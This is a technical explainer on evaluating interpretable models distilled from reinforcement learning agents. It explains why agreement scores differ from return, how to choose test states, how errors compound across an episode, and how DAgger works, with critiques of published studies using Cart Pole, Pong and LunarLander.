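# How to evaluate interpretable models of reinforcement learning agents

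## Why a policy cannot be tested like a classifier

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting, receiving numerical rewards, and adjusting itself to collect more of them. Training produces an agent, a rule for choosing actions that is usually encoded in a neural network too large to understand by reading it. To understand or replace the agent, researchers often build a student, a much simpler rule such as a decision tree, a rule list, a linear map or a short program. The student is useful only if it represents the agent faithfully or does the task well, so researchers need to test it.

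The standard way to test a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, is to run it on labelled examples kept out of training and report the share it gets right. A student can be scored the same way, by collecting some states, recording the agent's action in each, and counting how often the student chooses the same action. This score is easy to compute, but it means much less than it does for a classifier. Explaining why requires the basic vocabulary of sequential decisions.

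### The decision problem

A simple task can illustrate most of the definitions. A pole is attached by a free hinge to a cart on a frictionless track, and at each step the program pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents the version in Gymnasium, a library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and traces it to a paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson. The program receives four numbers, which Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* lists as the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Under Farama Foundation's rules, every step earns a reward of 1. An episode, meaning one run of the task, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart's centre moves more than 2.4 units from the middle, or the 500-step limit is reached. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds, according to the constants in OCaml's *package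 fehu*, a copy of the task for another programming language, so a perfect episode takes ten seconds.

The formal model behind such tasks is the Markov decision process. Definitions differ a little from paper to paper. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, fix the number of steps and attach rewards to states. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, attach rewards to a state and action together and let the task run on without a fixed end. A version that covers both has these parts:

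- a set of states s (for the cart, every combination of the four numbers);
- a set of actions a (push left, push right);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a horizon T, the number of steps an episode may last;
- a distribution of starting states (for the cart, all four numbers fall at random between −0.05 and 0.05).

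The word "Markov" means that once the present state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. This is why the cart's state includes two velocities, since positions alone would not show which way the pole is turning. If an episode stops early, the formulas treat it as staying in a final state with zero reward until step T.

### Policies and what they are worth

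A policy π is a rule that gives an action in every state, written π(s), or a probability for each action, written π(a | s). The agent is one policy and the student is another. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return in the cart task is simply the number of steps before the episode ends. Starting states vary, and in many tasks so do the transitions, so the figure of interest is the expected return J(π), the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce.

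The state value Vₜ^π(s) is the expected return from step t onwards when policy π is in state s. The action value Qₜ^π(s, a) is the same expectation after one change: the first action is a, whatever π would have chosen, and π takes over afterwards. As a formula,

Qₜ^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁^π(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and all values are zero once the horizon arrives. For a policy with no randomness, the state value is the action value of the policy's own choice. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two values,

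Advₜ^π(s, a) = Qₜ^π(s, a) − Vₜ^π(s).

It is negative when a would have been worse than what the policy does, and positive when it would have been better.

Suppose an agent that can always keep the pole up has 400 steps left. If the pole is almost upright and almost still, the agent can correct a push in either direction, so both action values are 400 and both advantages are 0. If the pole instead leans 11.5 degrees to the right and is turning further right at 0.2 radians per second, with the cart near the middle of the track, the two pushes have different values. A push to the right drives the cart back under the pole and keeps it up, so its action value is 400. After a push to the left, the pole passes 12 degrees on the second step whichever way the agent pushes next, so the action value is 2 and the advantage is −398.

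One more quantity matters for everything that follows. Write dₜ^π(s) for the probability that policy π is in state s at step t. At step 0 this is the distribution of starting states, and for a policy without randomness each later step follows from the one before:

dₜ₊₁^π(s′) = Σ dₜ^π(s) P(s′ | s, π(s)),

summed over the states s. The average over all T steps is the visitation distribution d^π(s), which measures how often the policy meets each state when it controls the environment itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use this average as the yardstick for judging learned policies. They also point out a practical limit: when nobody knows the dynamics of a complicated system, the only way to learn d^π is to run π and record where it goes.

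### A policy that people can read

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts interpretable policies into two groups. The first contains surrogates, which imitate an opaque agent. The second contains inherently understandable policies, where training produces a single readable policy and there is no opaque original to imitate. Policies in both groups may take the form of a tree, a set of rules, a graph, an equation or a program.

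A decision tree is the easiest to show. Each internal node tests one number in the state against a threshold, and each leaf holds an action. A tree for the cart could have three nodes, one test and two leaves:

```
pole angular velocity ≤ 0 ?
    yes → push left
    no  → push right
```

To choose an action, the agent starts at the top of the tree and follows the answers down to a leaf. *Basic Usage* prints a sample observation with a position of 0.012, a velocity of −0.010, an angle of 0.023 and an angular velocity of 0.015. The angular velocity is above zero, so the agent pushes right. The environment then returns four new numbers, and the agent starts again from the top. This tree is only an illustration, but Bastani and colleagues obtained a three-node tree that solved their own version of the task.

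The student and the agent can receive different inputs. In the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues' agent worked from screen images, while their tree received a handful of numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity. A decision tree may also be too hard for a person to follow. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that there is no agreed measure of interpretability. They separate the effort of working out one action, which takes a single path through the tree, from the effort of reading the whole tree. Neither kind of effort is a measure of whether the tree is faithful or performs well.

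Most work obtains a tree by imitation. In behaviour cloning, researchers run the agent, record its action in each state it visits, and fit the tree to these pairs by supervised learning. In DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, the tree then acts, the agent supplies the action it would have taken in each state the tree reached, and the tree is fitted again to the enlarged dataset. Q-DAgger, from Bastani and colleagues, also weights each state by the gap between the agent's state value there and the value of the worst available action. Other researchers optimise the reward directly, with no agent to copy. Some fix the shape of the tree in advance and tune its tests by gradient methods. Topin and colleagues instead treated building the tree as a decision problem, in which extra actions test one state variable at a time and the learner must choose using only the test results so far. Kohler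 and colleagues argue that this hidden information is a main reason why direct training so often fails. The reason they give for attempting it is that the best tree for the task may be quite different from the tree that best copies the agent. A directly trained tree can still be compared with an agent, but there is no original that it should resemble.

### How to test a classifier

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe the setting in which ordinary test accuracy makes sense. Take a program that recognises printed characters. The inputs x are images from some fixed probability distribution D(x), and each has a label y, the character it shows. The classifier h gives an answer h(x), and the loss L is 0 if the answer equals the label and 1 if it does not. The quantity of interest is the expected loss,

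Σ D(x) L(y, h(x)),

and the average loss over a set of examples estimates it. Held-out accuracy is one minus that average, taken over examples that played no part in training.

The classifier's average accuracy is trustworthy for several reasons. Its predictions don't affect the distribution that later images come from. Each image is drawn independently, so the uncertainty shrinks predictably as the number of images grows: at 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. Each image also has one right answer, and misreading a letter immediately adds one error without making later letters harder to read.

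### The inputs depend on the policy

In the sample observation, the tree pushed right. With the task's standard constants, that push makes the pole turn left at about 0.27 radians per second. A push to the left would have made it turn right at about 0.31 radians per second. Each action therefore affects what the policy observes next. Control engineers call this a closed loop, and it is why the formula for the visitation distribution includes the policy, whereas D(x) has no such term.

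Barto and Dietterich give the standard illustration. A learner copies a good human driver from records of the car's position and the driver's steering. The records contain only positions that a good driver gets into. At some point the learner makes a mistake and the car's right wheels leave the road. The driver was never in that position, so it appears neither in the training data nor in any test set drawn from the same records. The learner has no example to follow and may well crash. Barto and Dietterich note that even a copy that is 99.99% correct on the driver's states could perform arbitrarily badly. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the same mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states that the learner's own policy leads to.

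So the agreement between a student and its agent does not have a single value. One can average the matches over the agent's visitation distribution or over the student's:

agreement on the agent's states = Σ d^agent(s) × match(s)

agreement on the student's states = Σ d^student(s) × match(s)

where match(s) is 1 if both policies choose the same action in s and 0 otherwise. There is one case in which the choice makes no difference. If neither policy is random and the student matches the agent in every state that the agent can reach, the two follow the same paths from the same starts, and their returns are equal too. Anything short of that leaves room for the two figures to separate, because one mismatch can put the student somewhere the agent never goes, and errors there can lead to more errors. A perfect score on a finite sample of states is also short of it.

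A policy cannot be tested like a classifier when its actions affect its later inputs, but some decision problems have no such feedback loop. If a website picks a headline for each of many unrelated visitors, its choice for one visitor does not change who arrives next. The distribution of inputs stays fixed, so much of the classifier's test still applies.

### Ten thousand steps are not ten thousand examples

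Successive states in an episode are very similar. A cart rolling at half a metre per second moves one centimetre in 0.02 seconds, on a track almost five metres long. Its velocity changes faster, by roughly 0.2 metres per second with each push, but while the pole stays balanced the pushes alternate and the same few situations recur.

Splitting recorded steps at random into training and test data undermines the held-out test. Nearly every test state then has a close neighbour in the training set, often the step just before or just after, so the score reflects memorization as much as generalization. Holding out whole episodes avoids this.

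The other effect is a wider margin of error. Twenty full episodes of the cart task give 10,000 states, the same count as the images above, but if the student handles one moment of an episode badly, it probably handles the neighbouring moments badly too. Survey statisticians correct for this with a standard formula, in which N observations in clusters of size m, with correlation ρ within a cluster, carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the 10,000 states carry about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the standard error at 95% agreement rises from 0.2 to about 1.6 percentage points. If every step within an episode had the same result, the effective sample size would be 20. Readers therefore can't judge the precision of a result if the report gives the number of states but not the number of episodes.

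### The agent's action is not the right answer

The label on a test image records what the image shows, whereas the label on a test state records what the agent did there, which may be one of several good choices. Kohler, Akrour and Preux use a two-by-two grid world with the goal at the bottom right. A program can move in four directions, and only an action taken at the goal earns a reward. A tree with one test solves it by going right in the left column and down in the right column. But from the top left cell, going down first reaches the goal just as quickly, and at the goal all four actions are equally good.

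An agent that goes down from the top left and chooses "up" at the goal would earn exactly as much reward as the tree. Yet the two agree in only two of the four cells, so a test that counts each cell once would give 50% agreement between two perfect policies. This disagreement doesn't matter if the tree is meant to replace the agent, since no reward is lost, but it does matter if the tree is meant to describe how the agent behaves, since it is wrong about half the cells.

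When an agent's policy is stochastic, counting how often a model's actions match the agent's can reward the less faithful model. Suppose an agent pushes left with probability 0.9 in some state and right with probability 0.1. An exact copy that samples its action independently matches the agent's action 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a cruder model that always pushes left matches it 90% of the time. Evaluations of stochastic agents should therefore compare action probabilities rather than sampled actions.

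An agent can also choose the wrong action in some states. If the student chooses a better action there, a metric that counts matches with the agent treats the improvement as an error.

### The bill arrives later

Barto and Dietterich point out that a chess program makes a long series of moves before it learns whether it has won, and that the reward is zero at every move before the end. The cart task has the same difficulty, even though it gives a reward at every step. In the near-fall described earlier, the push that saves the pole and the push that leads to its fall both receive 1 point at once and another at the next step. The rewards differ only from the third step on, when one episode continues and the other has stopped.

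Therefore, neither the immediate reward nor a count of mismatches measures how much return a wrong decision loses. The advantage does, because it assigns the later loss to the step that caused it: −398 for the wrong push near the limit and 0 for either push near the upright position. However, the advantage has to be estimated, and an advantage computed for the agent assumes that the agent resumes control after a single different action. This assumption fails when the student is in control, because the student also chooses the actions that follow.

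These difficulties shape the evaluator's work. The evaluator first establishes what is claimed for the student, since a student meant to explain the agent must pass different tests from one meant to replace it. The evaluator then measures how well the student agrees with the agent, which requires deciding whose states to count, and weighs disagreements by their later consequences. After that, the evaluator puts the student in control and measures its return. If the student behaves differently from the agent, the evaluator tries to find out why. Explanations of single decisions and single moments need separate tests. Where nobody may let an untried policy act, as in much of medicine, the evaluator has to work from records made while some other policy was in control.

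## Deciding whether the model explains the agent or replaces it

An engineer who builds a decision tree from a trained agent may plan to keep the agent running and read the tree to find out what the agent does, or to replace the agent with the tree. The tree should reproduce the agent's mistakes if it is meant to explain the agent, because the engineer needs to know about them, but it should avoid those mistakes if it will replace the agent.

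Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, asks researchers to decide before they start which of the two they are doing. He extends Zhou's 2004 argument about extracting rules from neural networks, a setting with no feedback loop.

### Copying a model and getting the answer right

Take an input x with a right answer h(x). An opaque model answers f_B(x), a readable model answers f_W(x), and a loss ℓ measures how far apart two answers are. Bewley writes Zhou's two standards as

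fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(f_W(x), f_B(x))]

accuracy = 1 − E[ℓ(f_W(x), h(x))]

where E is the average over inputs. Wherever the opaque model is wrong, the readable model can match it or be right, but it can't do both. If an opaque classifier is right 90% of the time, a perfect copy is also right 90% of the time, and a perfectly accurate model has a fidelity of only 90%. Zhou's conclusion was that no realistic application calls for a compromise. Accuracy matters if the rules will replace the network, and fidelity matters if the network stays in use.

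The two standards can give very different results on real data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained neural networks to predict a quantity and then fitted a linear model to each network's predictions. For medical insurance costs, the linear model explained 92% of the variance in the network's output but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variance in the actual costs. A linear regression fitted directly to the data explained 78%, so it predicted costs better than the linear model fitted to the network.

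Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linear copy's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 both inside that range and in the richest tenth, but the ranking of the two models by prediction error reversed. Inside the range, the copy's error was 0.199 higher than the network's. In the richest tenth, where the network's error nearly doubled, the copy's error was 0.086 lower.

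Two classifiers can't differ in accuracy by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree, so a copy with 95% fidelity to a 90% accurate classifier is between 85% and 95% accurate. Fidelity doesn't limit the difference in return between two policies in this way. Suppose an agent's 500-step cart episode passes through the near-fall described earlier after 100 steps, and a student matches the agent everywhere on that path except there. The student agrees with the agent on 99.8% of the agent's states, but when it takes control, the pole falls two steps after the wrong push and the return is 102 instead of 500.

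### What there is to measure in a policy

Since a policy has no list of right actions to be scored against, Bewley takes the expected return as the closest substitute for accuracy. He also splits fidelity according to the states that enter the average. In his notation B stands for the black box (the agent) and W for the white box (the student):

- F_B is agreement on the agent's states.
- F_W is agreement on the student's states.
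- F_interesting is fidelity over states that the evaluator selects, perhaps because a lot of return depends on them.
- V̄_W is the student's expected return, and |V̄_W − V̄_B| is the gap between the two policies' returns.
- Δ(ρ_W, ρ_B) is the difference in how often the two policies produce each pair of state and action.

A student that scores well on one of these measures may score poorly on another. If the agent performs poorly, a student trained for high return has to behave differently from the agent to succeed. Training the student to match the agent's return doesn't ensure fidelity either, since very different policies can earn the same return, as the two perfect policies for the grid world did. A student trained for fidelity may earn a high or low return, because the training doesn't distinguish mismatches that barely affect return from those that greatly reduce it.

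The comparison of state-action frequencies can be an exception only when Δ is zero. Only one policy produces a given set of frequencies, so the two policies are then identical and every other measure is perfect too. Bewley notes that a small tree will rarely get there, and that reducing Δ part of the way may lower agreement or return. He doesn't mention that both frequencies are zero in any state that neither policy reaches, so even a perfect match doesn't show what the agent would do there.

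Bewley agrees with Zhou that there is "no coherent halfway point" between the two purposes. This is persuasive advice for training, where a loss function that mixes all these measures would probably produce a student that is mediocre at each. It seems too strong for testing. A hospital replacing an agent that its staff have learned to work with might reasonably want the new tree to perform as well as the old agent and behave much like it. The hospital can have both, as long as someone measures both and doesn't treat one as evidence for the other.

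### Four claims and the evidence for each

"Explaining the agent" is still too vague to test. It may mean that the model predicts what the agent does in ordinary conditions, that it predicts what the agent would do in conditions the agent has rarely met, or that a guarantee about the tree also holds for the network. A fourth claim is that the model can take over the agent's task.

| Claim | Measurement it needs | Measurements that do not support it |
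|---|---|---|
| The student predicts the agent where the agent normally goes | Agreement on the agent's states, over whole episodes kept out of training | The student's return; agreement on the student's states |
| The student predicts the agent elsewhere | Agreement on a stated set of other states, using the agent's answer in each | Agreement on the agent's usual states; either policy's return |
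| The student can take over the task | The student's return when it is in control, compared with the agent's return or a required level | Agreement on any sample of states |
| A property proved of the student also holds for the agent | A proof or test on the agent itself, or a proof that the two policies match everywhere the property depends on | The proof about the student alone; high average agreement; equal returns |

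Predictions about states the agent never visited are hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies which states were tested. These states might result from sensor faults, unusual starting positions, or putting the interpretable model in control. The evaluator also needs access to the agent, since a log contains no actions for states the agent never visited.

Average agreement between the model and the agent is especially weak evidence that a property proved for the model also holds for the agent. A property such as "the car never leaves the road" covers every state in some region. At 99% agreement, the agent acts differently from the model in 1% of the sampled states, and it may also do so in states outside the sample. A single bad action in any of these states may break the property.

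Return can legitimately be used to test an explanation only by detecting disagreement between the model and the agent. If both are deterministic and choose the same action in every state the agent visits, they earn the same return on average. A gap too large to be sampling noise therefore shows that they disagree in at least one of those states, but equal returns don't show that they agree.

### Checking Bewley's examples

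Bewley names four studies that, in his view, confused these aims, including one of his own. In that study, *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) fitted decision trees to the behaviour of simulated cars on five track layouts. They trained the trees to match the controller's acceleration in recorded states (F_B), then also let the trees drive and counted failures. In his later paper, Bewley says that medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest ones, although the largest were more than 99.9% accurate on test data.

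The original paper is more guarded. Bewley and colleagues write only that intermediate trees appear to fail less often, and suggest that fewer leaves may give smoother driving. A failure could be a collision or a stall in the traffic. Over 100 episodes, the heavily pruned trees averaged one or two failures for one controller and three or four for the other, so a twofold difference could reflect only a couple of failures. No finite tree can represent one of the controllers exactly, which limited accuracy on it to about 97.5%, so the 99.9% figure can only describe the other. Both controllers were hand-written programs rather than trained agents. The study suggests that agreement and failure rates can rank trees differently, but it is weak evidence for how much the rankings differ.

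In the same experiment, trees that Bewley and colleagues fitted to data from the largest track also predicted the controllers well on the other tracks. Trees fitted to data from the smallest track did not, probably because that track produced too few arrangements of vehicles.

Bewley's account of Bastani and colleagues is harder to accept. He says they analysed their tree to prove stability and robustness properties of the black box itself, but their paper presents the tree as the policy to be used, and the proofs are about the tree. On the cart task they report that neither the tree nor the network was stable, and they then proved stability for a different tree, copied from a different controller. Bewley also says they showed a gain in return over training for F_B, but their comparison in Pong was with DAgger, which already trains on states the student visits, so it doesn't isolate the difference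 from training for F_B.

The danger he describes is still real, and Bastani and colleagues give an example. In a simplified Pong, their network and a 31-node tree both scored a perfect 250. They then ran a formal check and found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle could miss the ball. The network did not have that fault, though they say they could not know whether it had others. The equal scores had hidden a difference in the property they wanted to prove. After repairing the tree, they proved that it never loses, but the proof doesn't extend to the network.

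The remaining two examples come from Bewley's account. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled an agent into fuzzy decision trees with the stated aim of making its policy more interpretable. According to Bewley, they trained the trees for F_B on a Mario game and then reported reward, which levelled off about 30% below the agent's and did not improve when the tree doubled in size. That shortfall would rule out the tree as an equal replacement for the agent, but it doesn't show how well the tree predicts the agent.

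The other study, by Nageshrao and colleagues in 2019, replaced a car-following controller with a set of fuzzy rules and compared the two policies' outputs at each moment of a drive. The cars they control may be in different states at the same moment, so comparing the output curves doesn't show whether the policies would act alike in the same state.

### A copy that outscores its agent

A series of studies using a method named SILVER shows what happens when the two purposes run together. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, set out to turn explanations of single decisions into a complete readable policy. They used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, to give each number in a state its share of the credit for the agent's action. They grouped the resulting lists of credits into as many clusters as there were actions, looked for states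 on the border between two clusters, and fitted a linear boundary to those states. For one agent on the cart task the boundary was

0.5x + 0.687ẋ + 1.09θ + θ̇ + 0.018 = 0,

where x and ẋ are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and θ̇ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The student pushes one way on one side of the boundary and the other way on the other. Li and colleagues judged these formulas by their return next to the agent's, which is evidence that the formulas can balance a pole.

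*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended the method to the video games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. A neural network reduced each screen to 16 numbers. Qian and Zhao picked one border state for each pair of actions, which gave 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man's 9 actions and 153 for RoadRunner's 18, and labelled each state with the agent's action. They then fitted decision trees and other simple models to only these states. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) dropped the border states and fitted the same kinds of model to every state the agent visited in 1,000 episodes.

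Both papers credit their measure of agreement to Li and colleagues:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1{π_student(s) = π_agent(s)}

This is the share of matching actions over a set of states S, so its value depends on S. Qian and Zhao average over 100 episodes without stating whether the agent or the student was in control, and Qian and colleagues don't specify the set either, so a reader can't tell whether the figures are F_B or F_W.

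The results below are for agents trained with DQN and PPO, two standard algorithms. Logistic regression here means a model that scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs and picks the action with the highest score.

| Study | Task and agent | Student | Agreement | Student's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao | RoadRunner, DQN | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly above the agent's |
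| Qian and Zhao | Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Noticeably below the agent's |
| Qian and colleagues | LunarLander, DQN | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% of the agent's |
| Qian and colleagues | LunarLander, DQN | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% of the agent's |

The RoadRunner tree may be a good replacement for its agent, but it is a poor explanation because it predicts the wrong action in almost half of the states counted. Some of the mismatched actions may have the same effect in the game, which would make the tree a better explanation than this figure suggests, but we can't tell from the return. If the tree's small advantage over the agent is more than noise, it also proves that the two behave differently.

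LunarLander, in which the policy must land a spacecraft gently, shows more clearly how outperforming the agent can make a model worse as an explanation. Qian and colleagues describe the DQN agent as one of the weaker ones, so the logistic regression's 198.4% is about double a modest score. Someone could study the regression closely and never learn why the agent lands badly, because the regression lands better. Bewley had warned that when the purpose is to understand the agent, a student that outperforms it is a bad result, because it may hide the agent's limitations.

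High agreement can also mislead. The agents that Qian and colleagues trained with a third algorithm, A2C, took a single action throughout both video games, so a tree with one leaf matched them perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly treat those results as uninformative. Agreement is also inflated, to a lesser degree, whenever an agent strongly favours one action, so an agreement score is easier to judge beside the score of a student that always chooses the agent's most common action.

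Both papers recognise that a student's agreement with the agent does not determine the student's return. Qian and colleagues therefore use return as the primary task-level measure and agreement as a secondary diagnostic. That ordering suits a student that will replace the agent. But they also claim that their students reflect the agent's actual behaviour, and agreement should be the primary measure for that claim.

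### Claims about more than actions

All the students so far predict only the agent's next action. A user may also want to know how well the agent is likely to do from here, or where it will go next. Bewley and Lawry (2021) argue in *TRIPLETREE* that a model of the policy alone can't answer many such questions. Each leaf of their tree predicts the agent's action, the discounted future reward, and the change in the state over the next step. The tree also records how often the agent moves from each leaf to each other leaf.

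Ordinary tree-building picks the test that most reduces the variety of actions within the resulting groups. Bewley and Lawry score a test on all three quantities at once,

Q* = θ_A Q_A / I_A + θ_V Q_V / I_V + θ_D Q_D / I_D,

where A, V and D stand for action, value and state change (the derivative), Q is the reduction in variety that the test achieves, I is the variety before any splitting, and the weights θ determine how much each quantity matters.

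Bewley and Lawry tested this on a simulated car on a straight road, with four agents that each pursued a different mix of rewards. Each kind of prediction was most accurate when the tree was built for it alone. With equal weights and up to 200 leaves, errors on actions and state changes fell more slowly than in the specialised trees but ended almost as low. The gap was larger for value. Bewley and Lawry attribute this to regions of the road where the value varies a lot but the action doesn't, so a split that improves one prediction doesn't improve the other. A tree may therefore predict an agent's actions almost perfectly and still misjudge their value. If a tree is claimed to predict both, an evaluator needs a separate error figure for each.

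None of these figures measures whether a person understands the agent any better. That requires tests with human participants, which must specify whether people are being tested on the model or the agent. The 50 people in the study by Qian and colleagues had to work out the tree's action, which a person can do perfectly even when the tree is wrong about the agent.

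## Choosing the states on which agreement is measured

The choice of test states can greatly change an agreement score. In an example below, a student agrees with its agent on 99% of the states that the agent visits, but on only about 63% of the states that the student visits itself.

### Five sets of test states

| Test states | How to collect them | Question that the agreement answers |
|---|---|---|
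| The agent's | Run the agent and record where it goes | How often does the student predict the agent in normal operation? |
| The student's | Run the student and ask the agent for its action in each state | How often does the student do what the agent would have done in its place? |
| A mixture | Pool both kinds, or let the policies share control | How often do the two agree when control is shared in these proportions? |
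| An even grid | Divide the range of each state variable into equal steps | In what share of this region do the two choose the same action? |
| Disturbed starts | Change ordinary states in a stated way | Does the student still follow the agent after this kind of disturbance? |

Pooling the states behind Bewley's F_B and F_W is rarely a good idea. If agreement is 99% on one set and 63% on the other, weighting them equally gives 81%, which isn't the agreement to expect when either policy is in control. A mixture makes sense only if the policies will share control, for example if the student acts until a supervisor hands over to the agent. Training data can also be an accidental mixture, since it may contain states that only earlier, discarded versions of the student visited.

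Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an even grid. They copied networks trained with DQN into decision trees and other simple models, and computed

agreement on the grid = (grid points where both choose the same action) / (all grid points).

One task was MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The state has only two numbers, position and velocity, so dividing each into 100 steps gave 10,000 points. Ordinary decision trees agreed with the agent more often with each added level of depth from 2 to 9, and trees with seven or more levels received about as much reward as the agent or slightly more.

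The grid was less informative on the cart task. For "soft" trees, which weigh all the state variables together at each node, agreement on the grid had no clear relation to return. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the grid covered many states that a good policy rarely meets, because every episode starts with all four state variables within 0.05 of zero. The grid was too wide in position and angle, but it was also too narrow in velocity. It limited both velocities to between −0.05 and 0.05, and under the task's constants a single push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2, so no two successive states of an episode can both lie inside the grid.

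Even a well-chosen grid gives every part of the region equal weight, however often the policy goes there. If the states that a policy visits fill 1% of the region, a student could score 99% on the grid and be wrong in every state the policy visits. A grid suits claims about a whole region, such as a safety property, although agreement at its points doesn't prove agreement between them. Grids also quickly become too large to evaluate as the number of variables grows. Ten steps per variable make 10,000 points for the cart, but 10¹⁷ for a simulated walking robot whose state has 17 numbers.

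To test disturbed starts, an evaluator can take states from the agent's episodes, alter them by a stated amount (three degrees added to the pole's angle, say), and check that the altered states are physically possible. The evaluator can then ask both policies for one action, or let both run on from there. Dahlin and colleagues did the latter from 400 grid points in MountainCar, where ordinary episodes start near the valley floor with zero velocity. They compared the return V̂ that each policy earned from each start s:

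error = √(mean of (V̂_agent(s) − V̂_student(s))²) / max |V̂_student(s)|.

For ordinary trees this error rose slightly with depth, even though agreement on the grid improved and the deeper trees matched the agent from ordinary starts. Dahlin and colleagues concluded that agreement predicted performance better than the error did. This is true for ordinary starts, but the error matters more if the car is expected to start halfway up a hill at speed.

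### How one mismatch leads to others

Behaviour cloning fits the student to the agent's states, so it controls disagreement only there. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much return the remaining disagreement can cost. Let ε be the share of the agent's states in which the student disagrees, let an episode last T steps, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. In the form that Ross and colleagues give, with costs turned into rewards, the bound is

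J(student) ≥ J(agent) − T²ε.

For two policies without randomness, the argument goes like this:

1. Start both policies in the same state and give them the same luck. They follow the same path until they reach a state in which they disagree.
2. Let εₜ be the chance that they disagree in the state that the agent reaches at step t. The chance that they have separated by step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ. The εₜ average to ε over the episode, so this sum is at most Tε.
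3. Once they have separated, the student loses at most 1 per step. Summing the chance of separation over T steps gives a loss of at most T × Tε.

Here ε is the true rate over the agent's visitation distribution, and a test sample only estimates this rate. Ross and colleagues call the bound tight because the loss does grow with the square of the horizon in some tasks.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and each step on the agent's path earns 1. At each step on that path, the student has a 1% chance of disagreeing with the agent, independently of earlier steps. After one mismatch it never gets back, so it earns nothing more and disagrees with the agent at every later step. The chance of an error-free episode is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. The expected number of steps lost is

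Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37,

summed from t = 1 to 100. If mismatches had no effect on later states, the loss would be 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. Agreement is 99% on the agent's states by assumption, but about 63% on the student's, because 37 of its 100 steps are mismatches.

The bound is useless in this case because T²ε is 100, the whole return. It better describes how the loss grows with the horizon when errors are rarer. At a 0.1% error rate, the student loses 4.9 steps in a 100-step episode and 18.8 in a 200-step episode, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss.

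Now suppose the student loses five steps at each mismatch, including the mismatch itself, and then returns to the agent's path. With the original 1% error rate, it loses about 5 steps out of 100 (4.7, allowing for episodes that end during a recovery) and agrees with the agent on about 95% of the states it visits. The loss now grows in proportion to the horizon.

An example from Kääriäinen (2006), cited by Ross and colleagues, falls in between. A model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time it has to use its own previous prediction. At a 1% error rate, the formula for this example gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps. So the same 99% agreement on the agent's states can mean a loss of 1, 5, 29 or 37 steps, depending on what the task allows after a mistake.

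### Training and testing on the student's states

DAgger deals with this problem during training. Its full procedure is:

1. Fit a first student by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the current student for some new episodes. The agent may take a share of the actions in early rounds, because a poor first student can wander into states that later students will never see.
3. Ask the agent what it would do in each state visited, whoever was in control, and add these pairs to all the earlier data.
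4. Fit a new student to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the student that does best in validation.

Asking the agent is cheap when it is a neural network, and much less so when the "agent" is a human driver.

Ross and colleagues explain why errors on the student's own states are the ones to reduce. Let ε_S be the share of the student's states in which it disagrees with the agent. Suppose also that a single wrong action in any of these states costs at most u in expected return if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. Then

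J(student) ≥ J(agent) − uTε_S.

This can be proved by letting the student control the first t steps and the agent control the rest. Moving the handover one step later replaces one of the agent's actions with the student's, so the expected return changes by the agent's advantage for the student's action. The change is zero where the policies agree and a loss of at most u where they disagree. The total change from moving the handover from the start of the episode to the end is the sum of T such changes.

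The bound is useful if the agent can recover from any single mistake within a few steps, because then u is small. In the near-fall of the cart task, where one wrong push loses 398 of the remaining 400 points, u is almost as large as the horizon. High agreement on the student's states is therefore reassuring only if none of the few mismatches is so damaging.

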